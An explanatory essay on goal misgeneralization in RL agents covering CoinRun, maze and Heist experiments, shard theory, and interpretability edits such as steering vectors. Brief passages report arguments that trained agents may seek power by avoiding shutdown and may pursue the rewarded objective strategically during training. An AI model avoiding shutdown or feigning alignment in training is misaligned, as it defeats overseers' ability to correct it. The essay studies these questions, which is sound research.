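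Shard theory still leaves room for utility functions. Udell describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", and expects agents whose shards bargain well to behave roughly as if they were maximizing a blend of values. Agents whose shards bargain badly might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. He also admits that the theory has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and that it probably won't work out, given the usual odds for such theories.

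### Why the corner can't be the whole goal

Turner also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the details of shard theory. Because the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 region, a mouse that cared only about the corner would usually have reached the corner, received nothing, and had no reason to go on to the cheese. But the network learned to get the cheese in nearly every training episode, so it must have learned more than "go to the corner". Turner concludes that it learned several goals, which became active in different situations and not all of which would have earned full reward alone.

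The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion needs more support. A mouse with the goal "go to the top-right region and take any cheese there" would also have collected every reward in training, and one could call that a single goal. The test results are evidence against this goal. Mini and colleagues had removed all mazes with cheese in that region, and the mouse still reached the cheese in 71.4% of the rest, which a mouse with this goal would have done only by accident. The other obvious candidate, "get the cheese wherever it is", also fits the training mazes but does not easily explain the 28.6% of test mazes where the mouse failed to reach the cheese. Training would have fully rewarded both of these simple goals, but neither describes this mouse.

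The argument applies only where the proxy fails to earn full reward in training. A single wrong goal is a much better description of the networks trained with the cheese confined to a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 corner, which did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

### The dispute over training-compatible goals

Turner used the maze results to criticise a common way of modelling what agents learn. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, had argued that trained agents would tend to seek power in new situations, for instance by avoiding being shut down. To prove this, she assumed that an agent's goal is a random draw from what she called the training-compatible goal set,

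$$G_{\text{train}} = \{R : \text{the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for } R\}.$$

Turner objects that this assumption predicts the maze results badly. Goals in the set can reward anything outside training, so some favour the bottom-left square of every new maze. In a new maze with 100 open squares, a goal drawn uniformly at random would be equally likely to value each square most, so the cheese or the corner would come top only 2% of the time. The mouse favours these two targets far more often. Turner says that before seeing any test results, he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese more strongly once there. He based this on which features had accompanied reward in the past.

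Krakovna accepts that the set doesn't predict where a particular agent will go. She says her result needs only the tendency to seek power, which she expects from most goals, including those that apply only in some contexts. She also defends utility functions as the best formalism available for goals, and asks whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to one context, or some other mathematical object. Turner concedes that he has no rival formalism, but replies that this doesn't make the random-draw assumption any more likely to be true.

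Another participant in the exchange argued that a reward function can describe an agent accurately even if the network stores nothing like it, much as a moving object has momentum whatever is written on its label. Turner agrees that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but he objects that doing so doesn't help predict what the agent will do next. This objection counts heavily against drawing goals at random, but much less against utility functions as such, because a formula like Grietzer and Turner's own makes predictions that someone could test on new mazes.

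### The case for one goal

The CoinRun agent fits a single-goal description better than the mouse does. Jacob Hilton, who co-created the Procgen games, wrote that there was "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. Its behaviour supports this, since it nearly always goes right and the coin has little or no effect on it. This can be the best short description of what the agent does even though the network's actor and critic learned different targets.

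Agents in mazes also show some evidence of consistent preferences. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices between objects from one score per object, as one would expect if the agents had stable values. But they counted which object each agent reached more often over many mazes, which averages out the effects of distance that Mini and colleagues found in individual mazes. An agent can prefer crosses to rings overall and still go for whichever is nearer in a particular maze.

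A critic of the maze study argued that the mixed behaviour comes from imperfect training. He predicted that slightly better training, for example with the cheese at the bottom right in some of the mazes, would produce a mouse that simply finds cheese. The three distances would then stop mattering, because there would be few failures left to predict. He also expected a more advanced learning algorithm, one that builds a model of its environment, to get the cheese over 90% of the time after the same training.

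Turner replied that the network was large enough and had trained enough. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even a mouse trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region occasionally went to the top right instead of to the cheese. He said he would be somewhat surprised if the more advanced algorithm exceeded 90%, and very surprised if it exceeded 99%.

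The objection fails if "imperfect" means that the mouse had not mastered its training mazes, but it is probably right if "imperfect" means that the mazes lacked variety. Both Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that mice trained on more varied mazes went for the cheese more reliably. But every reported case of goal misgeneralization depends on a gap in the training data. A defender of separability therefore can't dismiss the mixed goal as a product of narrow training and still treat the wrong goal, which has the same cause, as evidence about how agents are built.

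The essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* offers a more general reason to expect single goals. A wrapper-mind is an agent with one fixed goal that governs everything it does. The essay accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, but argues that they won't last if the training environments are varied enough. Its reason is that any collection of heuristics amounts to pursuing some proxy for reward, and that proxy will fail in some environment. Training then keeps correcting the agent until it explicitly represents the rewarded objective and pursues it everywhere. According to the essay, the agent also has to invent heuristics in a thoroughly new situation, and it needs some stable goal to decide which ones are worth inventing.

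A commenter on the essay replied that this confuses how an agent is organised with what it wants. A capable agent with a single goal of its own could pursue the rewarded objective during training for purely strategic reasons, and it would be indistinguishable in training from an agent that really had that objective. The commenter also argued that inventing new heuristics doesn't require one master goal. An agent could have a context-bound habit of stopping to think when its surroundings are unfamiliar, and use its general planning ability as a tool whenever the habit is triggered. The essay's author conceded that the ability to generate heuristics might itself emerge from a system of shards.

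The author and the commenter still disagreed about an agent that can win games it has never seen. The author thought it must carry some general notion of winning from game to game, while the commenter thought it might pursue a different target in each game, prompted by features it had learned to recognise, with nothing staying fixed. The maze mouse result can't settle this, because the mouse only ever played one game. The argument for a single goal is therefore a prediction about more capable agents, and it gives no reason to say that the mouse has one.

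### What becomes of "kept its skills and had the wrong goal"

The phrase is a fair summary of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but both halves need qualifying for the mouse trained on the 5-by-5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose, so it did not simply have the wrong goal. More accurately, the intended goal carried over to some mazes and not to others, and its influence faded with distance. Skills often fade in the same way as conditions become less like those in training, so the difference between a skill that generalizes and a goal that doesn't becomes one of degree.

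The claim that the mouse stayed capable is also less secure. If the mouse always went to the corner, the cheese would seem to play no part, and an observer could attribute every failure to reach the cheese to the mouse's goal. Since the mouse does go for the cheese under some conditions, a failure may also mean that it couldn't find the route.

The same network reached the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. This gives some support to separability, since we would expect it if the network applied one route-finding skill to two targets. But in training the network had practised both going to the top right and then closing in on the cheese, so a separate set of habits for each could also have produced these journeys.

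## Whether the retained skills are general

In the CoinRun and maze tests, Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin or the cheese. Everything an agent needed for jumping or finding a route looked and worked as it had in training, so it isn't clear how much we learn from its skills surviving.

To put this more exactly, divide what the agent sees into $h$, the layout and hazards, and $g$, the goal cues, such as where the coin is. The CoinRun test kept the mix of hazards and changed only how the goal cues relate to them:

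$$p_{\text{test}}(h) = p_{\text{train}}(h), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(g \mid h) \neq p_{\text{train}}(g \mid h).$$

If an agent's jumps depend only on $h$, they will work about as often in the test as on any ordinary new level. The skill has then generalized to new inputs of the kind it was trained on, while the goal has failed to generalize to a kind of input that training never included.

Suppose the researchers had instead kept the coin at the wall and given the enemies unfamiliar shapes. An agent that kept running for the wall but died on the way would have kept its target but lost its skill. By the same reasoning, we would conclude that goals generalize and capabilities do not.

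*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts such changes by the part of the problem they affect. In its example of a small grid game, a change can affect where the agent starts, how the world behaves (obstacles that stood still begin to move), the rewards, what the agent sees of the same situation, or how the policy is run. Under this classification, moving the coin changes only the starting situation.

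### Changes that break the skills

The agents' skills failed when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast in CoinRun (their slides don't include a failure rate) and when Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere-visiting agent's view. Both changes altered everything the agent saw, including the goal cues, so they don't show whether skills or goals are more fragile.

Earlier work had measured this kind of failure. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a single CoinRun level until the agents collected the coin every time. When only the style of the background changed, the success rate fell to 34.6%. They also trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes, and tested them on 1,000 different levels with the other half. Agents trained with random patches of the image masked out, an existing method for improving generalization,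 succeeded on 39.8% of the test levels.

Lee and colleagues partly fixed these failures by putting a random layer in front of the network and resetting it at every training iteration, so that colours and textures kept changing while the layout stayed recognisable. Success rose to 78.1% in the single-level experiment and 58.7% in the larger one. None of these figures carries over directly to the goal misgeneralization experiments, whose agents typically trained on 100,000 levels. An agent that has seen only one level may have memorised it.

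*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov and Zelezetsky, 2026) isolates the effect of appearance more cleanly, using a platform game in which the researchers can change one aspect of the picture at a time while the control problem stays fixed. Changing the background or the lighting and colour often made their standard agent fail almost completely, but changing how the player's character looked did comparatively little harm. Under several of the changes, the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task.

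That last result is nearly the reverse of CoinRun, since the agent kept moving forward but lost the skill. This is weak evidence that it kept its goal, though, because moving forward may be a habit that depends very little on what the agent sees.

Agents can also fail when a game gets easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that shouldn't trouble a person. In Freeway, for example, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They compared agents with people who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games, while even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half of its performance on 10.

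This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose variations where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do at least as well as before. Atari agents also train repeatedly on nearly identical situations, so we expect their skills to be more brittle than those of an agent trained on thousands of different levels.

The Pong example is more informative than the averages. The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents did worse. Maps of which pixels affect such an agent's actions most highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily think the agent was tracking the ball.

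The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball, just as the CoinRun agent uses the right-hand wall as a proxy for the coin. Returning a ball is surely a skill, so by the usual definitions the Pong agent has a capability failure, while the CoinRun agent has a goal failure. But Blüml and colleagues call the Pong policy "misaligned". Both failures could have the same cause, and whether we call each one a failure of skill or of goal may depend only on what the proxy stood for.

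### Inside one CoinRun network

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four co-workers examined a network trained to play CoinRun to find out what it responded to. They had trained it for around 2 billion steps, and it failed about one level in 200. It had no memory, and neither did the agent that Langosco and colleagues later trained.

They began with the critic's estimate of success and asked what in the picture pushed it up or down. Let $A$ be the activity in one of the network's hidden layers, and $F$ the function that turns this activity into the critic's estimate. The contribution of each part of the layer is

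$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In effect, this raises the activity gradually from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect on the estimate along the way. The contributions sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole change in the estimate.

The researchers calculated these contributions for a few thousand images and compressed them into a handful of recurring patterns. They interpreted each pattern by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to buzzsaws (stationary obstacles that kill the player), one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to either the player or an enemy moving right.

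They then tested these labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so the later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. They did the same for enemies moving left in another copy of the network, and ran each version on 10,000 levels without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by what the player hit.

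| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The first edit made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left deaths from other causes roughly unchanged. The second also increased deaths from enemies moving right, but the same blindness may explain this, because enemies can turn round. Neither edit had a measurable effect on the agent's other abilities.

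The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network hit visible ones. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting them. Trying to remove more than about half of the network's ability to see buzzsaws damaged other abilities too.

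These results suggest that the agent's skill at crossing levels depends on several partly separate responses, each triggered by a different kind of object. One of the agent's rare natural failures is consistent with this. An enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far right and hit the saw. The agent had no memory, so it could respond only to hazards it could currently see.

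However, the edits removed information about a hazard, which would impair even a very general skill. If an agent planned its route on a map of all known dangers and someone deleted the buzzsaws from the map, it would run into buzzsaws but still avoid every other danger, just as the edited network did. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a set of separate reflexes from a single avoidance routine that gets its information from several detectors.

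The edits also don't show whether the skill is separate from the goal, because both targeted hazards. They separated avoiding buzzsaws from avoiding enemies, and no one would call one of those a goal and the other a capability. If anything, this means that an edit that stopped an agent from going for coins but left its jumping intact would be weaker evidence that goals and capabilities are separate. The same caution applies to other researchers' work that changed where a maze agent goes by editing its activity.

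### How many levels a skill takes

The evidence so far favours the heuristics reading, but "context-bound" can make these agents sound narrower than they are. Agents with enough training succeed on new levels, which they could not do if they had only memorised a sequence of moves.

Before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization, researchers had studied how many training levels agents need to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun for this purpose and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. With fewer than 4,000, agents did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the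 experiment to all 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

The 2019 paper also describes agents trained without this variety, on a fixed sequence of levels where completing one led to the next. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers put levels in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that helped with new ones.

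Hilton and his colleagues ran a similar comparison in CoinRun. They varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. The table shows their results on unseen levels.

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed, first agent | Unseen levels completed, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 64.1% |
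| 1,000 | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| 3,000 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

There is no point in this table at which memorised moves turn into a general skill. The skill simply covers more layouts as training does. The inside of the network seemed to change as well. With 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. With more levels, two researchers judged that more of the features corresponded to sensible things such as coins and hazards. (They call their ratings subjective and their explanation, that diverse training produces interpretable features, "highly unproven".)

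CoinRun's level generator varies the layout widely but draws everything from a small set of images. Hilton and his co-workers think that a network can recognise the objects from small configurations of pixels. This works well as long as the images stay the same. It would explain why a CoinRun agent can handle a new arrangement of gaps but still fail when the contrast changes.

The same explanation covers the misplaced coin. Training varied the layout but never the coin's position, so the agent's skill carried over to new layouts and the agent ignored the coin when it was moved. We can explain this without assuming that skills and goals are different kinds of thing.

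The coin test doesn't settle whether skill at crossing 100,000 layouts is already general enough to serve another goal. A defender of separability could still claim that it is, and may be right. But in training, the way to the coin always led to the right, so an agent could be excellent at moving right and poor at climbing back to the left for a coin it had passed. The 2018 CoinRun paper includes a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered across platforms, in which the player sometimes has to retrace its steps. The researchers trained agents on this version from scratch, for 2 billion steps, but didn't test whether an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun already had the skills for it or could acquire them quickly.

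### Shifting both sides by the same amount

If being context-bound is a matter of degree, someone could measure whether skills are less context-bound than goals. Let $a$ be the size of a change to the cues that the skill depends on, and $b$ the size of a change to the goal cues. Let $S(a,b)$ be the share of levels that the agent crosses alive, and $T(a,b)$ the share in which it heads for the coin when it has a choice. The coin test compares $S(0,b)$ with $T(0,b)$. A fair test of which generalizes better would compare

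$$S(a,0) \quad\text{with}\quad T(0,b), \qquad \text{where } a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally large.}$$

Changing the goal and the obstacles together makes an agent's failures hard to interpret. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learns to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid while avoiding lava in a fixed position. The test for goal misgeneralization moves both the goal and the lava. If the agent fails to reach the goal, we can't tell from its score alone whether it was heading for the old corner or couldn't cope with the new lava.

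The hard part is deciding when two changes are equally large. Counting altered pixels doesn't work, because changing a few pixels may barely affect one agent but make another fail. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the drops in performance hard to interpret.

A better measure would be how often two correlated features, such as the coin and the end wall, appeared separately in training. We could test a skill the same way by putting a red post beside every buzzsaw in training and then moving the posts away. An agent that had learned to jump when it saw a post would clear every buzzsaw in training but run into them once the posts were moved.

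Researchers could then make the link fail in a small share of cases during training, separately for coins and for buzzsaws, and measure how many exceptions it takes before the agent stops relying on each proxy. They should count encounters rather than levels, because a level can contain several buzzsaws but only one coin. The agent loses the same reward whether it hits a buzzsaw or runs past the coin, so the stakes would already be similar.

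They would also need to check that the changed levels aren't simply harder, by training new agents on them directly. Lee and colleagues did this to find out how well an agent could do with unfamiliar visual themes. *ARROW* (2026) lists existing settings that remove CoinRun's backgrounds, draw its objects in a single colour or generate new images for them. These settings affect the whole game, so the experiment would still need a version that can alter coins and hazards separately.

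If agents gave up the post after far fewer exceptions than they needed to give up the wall, skills would really be more robust than goals, at least in this game. If both took about the same number, the original contrast would be due more to what the researchers chose to move. Shah and colleagues have called for a related, larger-scale estimate of what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary later. Also counting the features that break the agent's skills would show how often an agent stays competent when its environment changes.

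## What has been found inside the networks

Mini and colleagues also examined the network controlling the mouse that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, to find out whether it represents a target and, if so, where.

The researchers could read and change two kinds of numbers in the network, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes from each picture before choosing a move. In a network that processes images, activations come in grids called channels. The network fills each grid by applying the same small filter across the picture, so a number near the top left of a channel mostly reflects what is near the top left of the maze.

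An activation edit changes some of these numbers partway through the calculation, and the remaining layers then run as usual. It does not change the weights, unlike the edits that blinded the CoinRun network to buzzsaws.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the mouse's network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with positive values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

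To find out whether later layers use these values, they ran the network on one maze but swapped in the 11 channels' values from another. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's likeliest move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese positions differed, and 11% of the time when they matched. (Even a perfect cheese tracker would not produce a change every time, since both positions may lie down the same branch.)

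The researchers also calculated how much each swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and these results were less favorable.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese could be elsewhere. They still had about 70% of that effect when its position matched, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they would expect if the channels held only the cheese's position, and suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also point out that many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares.

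### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and looked at the direct route to it. If $a_i$ is the correct move at square $s_i$, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes it, the score for a route of $t$ steps is

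$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

This is a kind of average probability of making the right move, so long routes don't score lower just for being long. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. Editing all 11 channels raised it only to 0.695. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. It would arrive more often, because it can recover from a wrong move.

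Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting cheese that they did not find.

The edits also worked less well for targets further from the route between the mouse's start at the bottom left and the top-right corner. One of the researchers guessed, without running the numbers, that in the largest mazes they could redirect the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Part of this decline occurs because the unedited mouse rarely goes to those places either. Mini and colleagues compared the edited and unedited scores and found that the edit made the mouse more likely to reach its target at every distance from the usual route, but the effect was often too weak to overcome the mouse's tendency to go to the top right.

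### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes a whole layer at once. To make one for cheese, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, keeping the mouse at the starting square. They then subtracted one set of activations, $A$, from the other:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{with cheese}) - A(\text{without cheese}).$$

As the mouse moved around, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every step:

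$$A' = A + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector, which at the starting square must give the activations for a maze without cheese. Turner explains that this is no longer guaranteed once the mouse has moved, because the picture has changed. In a test on 100 mazes, the subtraction still made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of a similar size made its moves incoherent, so disturbing the layer was not enough to produce this effect.

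Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few mazes it did not. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to work mainly by removing the information that there is cheese at a particular place. This would also explain why adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more than usual, since the mouse could already see the cheese.

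Turner found a second vector by comparing an ordinary maze with one altered to open a path to a higher square at the top right. Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the top-right corner, even in some mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner says he doesn't know why.

The corner vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, but not always as intended. In one maze it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. When Turner added 20 times the usual amount, the mouse became much more likely to move down or left.

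When the researchers both subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The effects roughly add up, which suggests that the pulls of the cheese and the corner depend on partly different activity.

It is less clear that either vector changes the mouse's goal. Both came from changing the maze, by removing cheese or opening a path. Mini and colleagues suggest that the corner vector raises the priority of going to the corner. The vector could instead falsely signal to later layers that a path to the corner is open.

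### A belief or a motive?

A reader of the maze study raised the same doubt about channel 55, which might encode a belief about where the cheese is rather than part of the mouse's motivation. A hungry person who hears that a restaurant has moved will walk to a different address but still want the same thing. If the 11 channels hold only a belief, the edits show that false information can mislead the mouse, which defenders of both the separability reading and the heuristics reading would expect.

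One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the calculation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location, and that any motive will look like ordinary mechanical steps when examined closely enough. The reader agreed, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent, whose complicated plans might change in unpredictable ways. Another team member said that different cheese-tracking channels seem to make the mouse pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, which would mean that the channels do more than represent a location.

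Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding AI systems requires distinguishing their beliefs from their goals. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as a goal. He describes two kinds of criteria for what an internal state represents. One is based on information, or what the state correlates with, and the other on use, or what the state causes.

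The cheese-tracking channels do well on both criteria, since they vary with the cheese's position and editing them moves the mouse. But these results don't show whether the channels represent where the cheese is or where the mouse should go. Cheese was only ever something for this mouse to go to, so both representations would have the same causes and much the same effects.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from lasting ones, which it would hold in its weights. On this view, a lasting desire for cheese would be in the mouse's weights, and editing channel 55 would not change it.

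Some of the evidence favours the belief interpretation. When Mini and colleagues swapped in values from another maze, the mouse went to where the cheese was in that maze if the spot was near the training region, but not if it was far away. Later layers apparently treated the false location much as they would treat real cheese there.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* adds evidence from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. Probes could detect whether the maze contained cheese from almost every layer of the same network, wherever the mouse and the cheese were. But the cheese changed the mouse's moves noticeably only when it was nearby. The information was therefore available even when it had little influence on behaviour, which suggests that the pull towards the cheese depends on more than that information being present. The study used mazes without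 walls, which did not appear in training, so the mouse may behave differently in ordinary mazes.

A direct test would need an agent for which cheese is sometimes bad. Researchers could train a new mouse in mazes with either a blue or a red floor. On a blue floor, the mouse would earn a reward for reaching the cheese. On a red floor, it would lose points for touching the cheese and would have to reach an exit by a route that avoids it. After training, the researchers could look for channels that track the cheese and edit them to mark an empty square.

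| What the channels encode | Blue floor | Red floor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | Mouse goes to the marked square | Mouse avoids the marked square |
| Where to go | Mouse goes to the marked square | Mouse goes to the marked square |

Researchers should also check the channels before editing them. If a channel marks the cheese only on blue floors, it encodes a target and not just an object's location. This test can't be run on the original mouse, because it never had a reason to avoid cheese. Its network may not contain a separate belief and motive, since training never required the two to be distinct.

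### Channels that point up or right

The network must at some stage turn locations into moves. A follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examines the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the move. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. The values in channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the mouse should go up and 1.9 when it should go right.

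The next test used mazes in which the mouse was at a fork and channel 121 had a total above 30. The table compares 1,000 mazes with cheese in the training region to 1,000 with cheese elsewhere.

| Cheese position | Cheese was up | Corner was up | Mouse went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |

High activity in this channel led to the same move in both sets of mazes. In the training region that move led to the cheese, but elsewhere it more often led towards the corner. Channel 73 showed nearly the same pattern for moving right. (The author warns that the contrast is probably exaggerated, because forks tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.)

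To check that channel 121 affects behaviour, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The edit had weakened a signal to go up, which was usually unhelpful when the cheese was at the bottom. It had not partly corrected the mouse's goal, though the scores alone might suggest that. In mazes with the cheese at the top, the same edit could make the mouse less successful.

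The switch from cheese to corner suggests that the network has combined the target with the route by this layer. The channel gives a direction and contains no separate "cheese" or "corner" that someone editing the network could replace. This doesn't show that the two were never separate earlier in the network, since even a planner with a separate goal eventually has to output a direction.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes that many components each push towards a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. If so, the network might never select a target, and the mouse would go wherever the total push was greatest. This would fit the heuristics reading, but the study doesn't trace the components back to earlier layers, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

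### One set of channels for four targets

In a 2026 study, researchers examined a network trained on Heist, a Procgen game with more targets. The agent may need to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open matching locks and reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, for about 800 million steps, until it mastered the game.

They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it take the green key first in 94% of runs. Subtracting 5.8 led it to the red key in 52%. The agent still found its way around the maze in most runs, so the edits changed where it went without destroying its ability to navigate.

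The effect differed in other layers. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. The gem was the hardest object to target. The best edit to the first layer sent the agent there in 50% of runs, and the best edit to the fourth did so in 3%. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to predict which number will send the agent to which object.

The network responds to different objects through the same channels, rather than having an equivalent of a cheese channel for each. When the researchers swapped the object at the end of a T-shaped maze, these channels followed nearly the same pattern as the agent approached, but at a different level of activity for each object. The average correlation between the patterns was 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. To check whether the channels were mixing separate signals, the researchers trained sparse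 autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with few active at once. Individual features could still redirect the agent to several objects.

The researchers also found that strongly negative activity marks areas the agent still has to visit, and that the activity rises towards zero as the agent collects each object. Adding a number may therefore work by making the activity look like that of a later stage in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next. But the researchers admit that this doesn't explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key.

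On this explanation, the edit might change something like a belief about how much of the game is finished. Similarly, a person who wrongly thinks they have already been to the bank will go on to the post office, though their list of errands hasn't changed.

In another test, the researchers set the activity to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went into the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. The edit therefore controlled where the agent went, not which kind of object it pursued.

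These activations are often zero, so this is better evidence about how the network normally works than the uniform additions, which can push activity outside its normal range. In a related experiment on single channels, most of the values that redirected the agent were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. An edit of that size may work through a pathway that the network never uses in ordinary play. The study also covers only one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single saved version of that network.

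The researchers also trained probes to identify the agent's current target and its next direction from each layer.

| Layer | Target identified | Direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
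| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They interpret this as two stages: the network first identifies the target, then determines the direction. The order is plausible, but the stages overlap a good deal. Direction can be read from the third convolutional layer, where target accuracy peaks, almost as easily as from any later layer.

The target is also easy to work out from the screen, because the keys always come in the same order. A probe might therefore succeed by detecting which keys are left, even if the network contains no separate signal for its current goal.

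### How far the redirection goes

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* checks for this problem by also training probes on the agent's raw observations. The agent plays Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but they did about as well from the observations alone. Steering the agent with vectors taken from the probes did not make it pursue other goals.

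Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as for gathering coal or hunting cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the roughly 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This supports selective training and shows that a small part of the network can hold the change.

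Each set of weights came from training on one task. The researcher interprets them as goal-specific reflexes and found no common set of goal weights that could be given an arbitrary new target. These results are preliminary and come from one agent, and the search may have missed a goal stored in a less obvious way.

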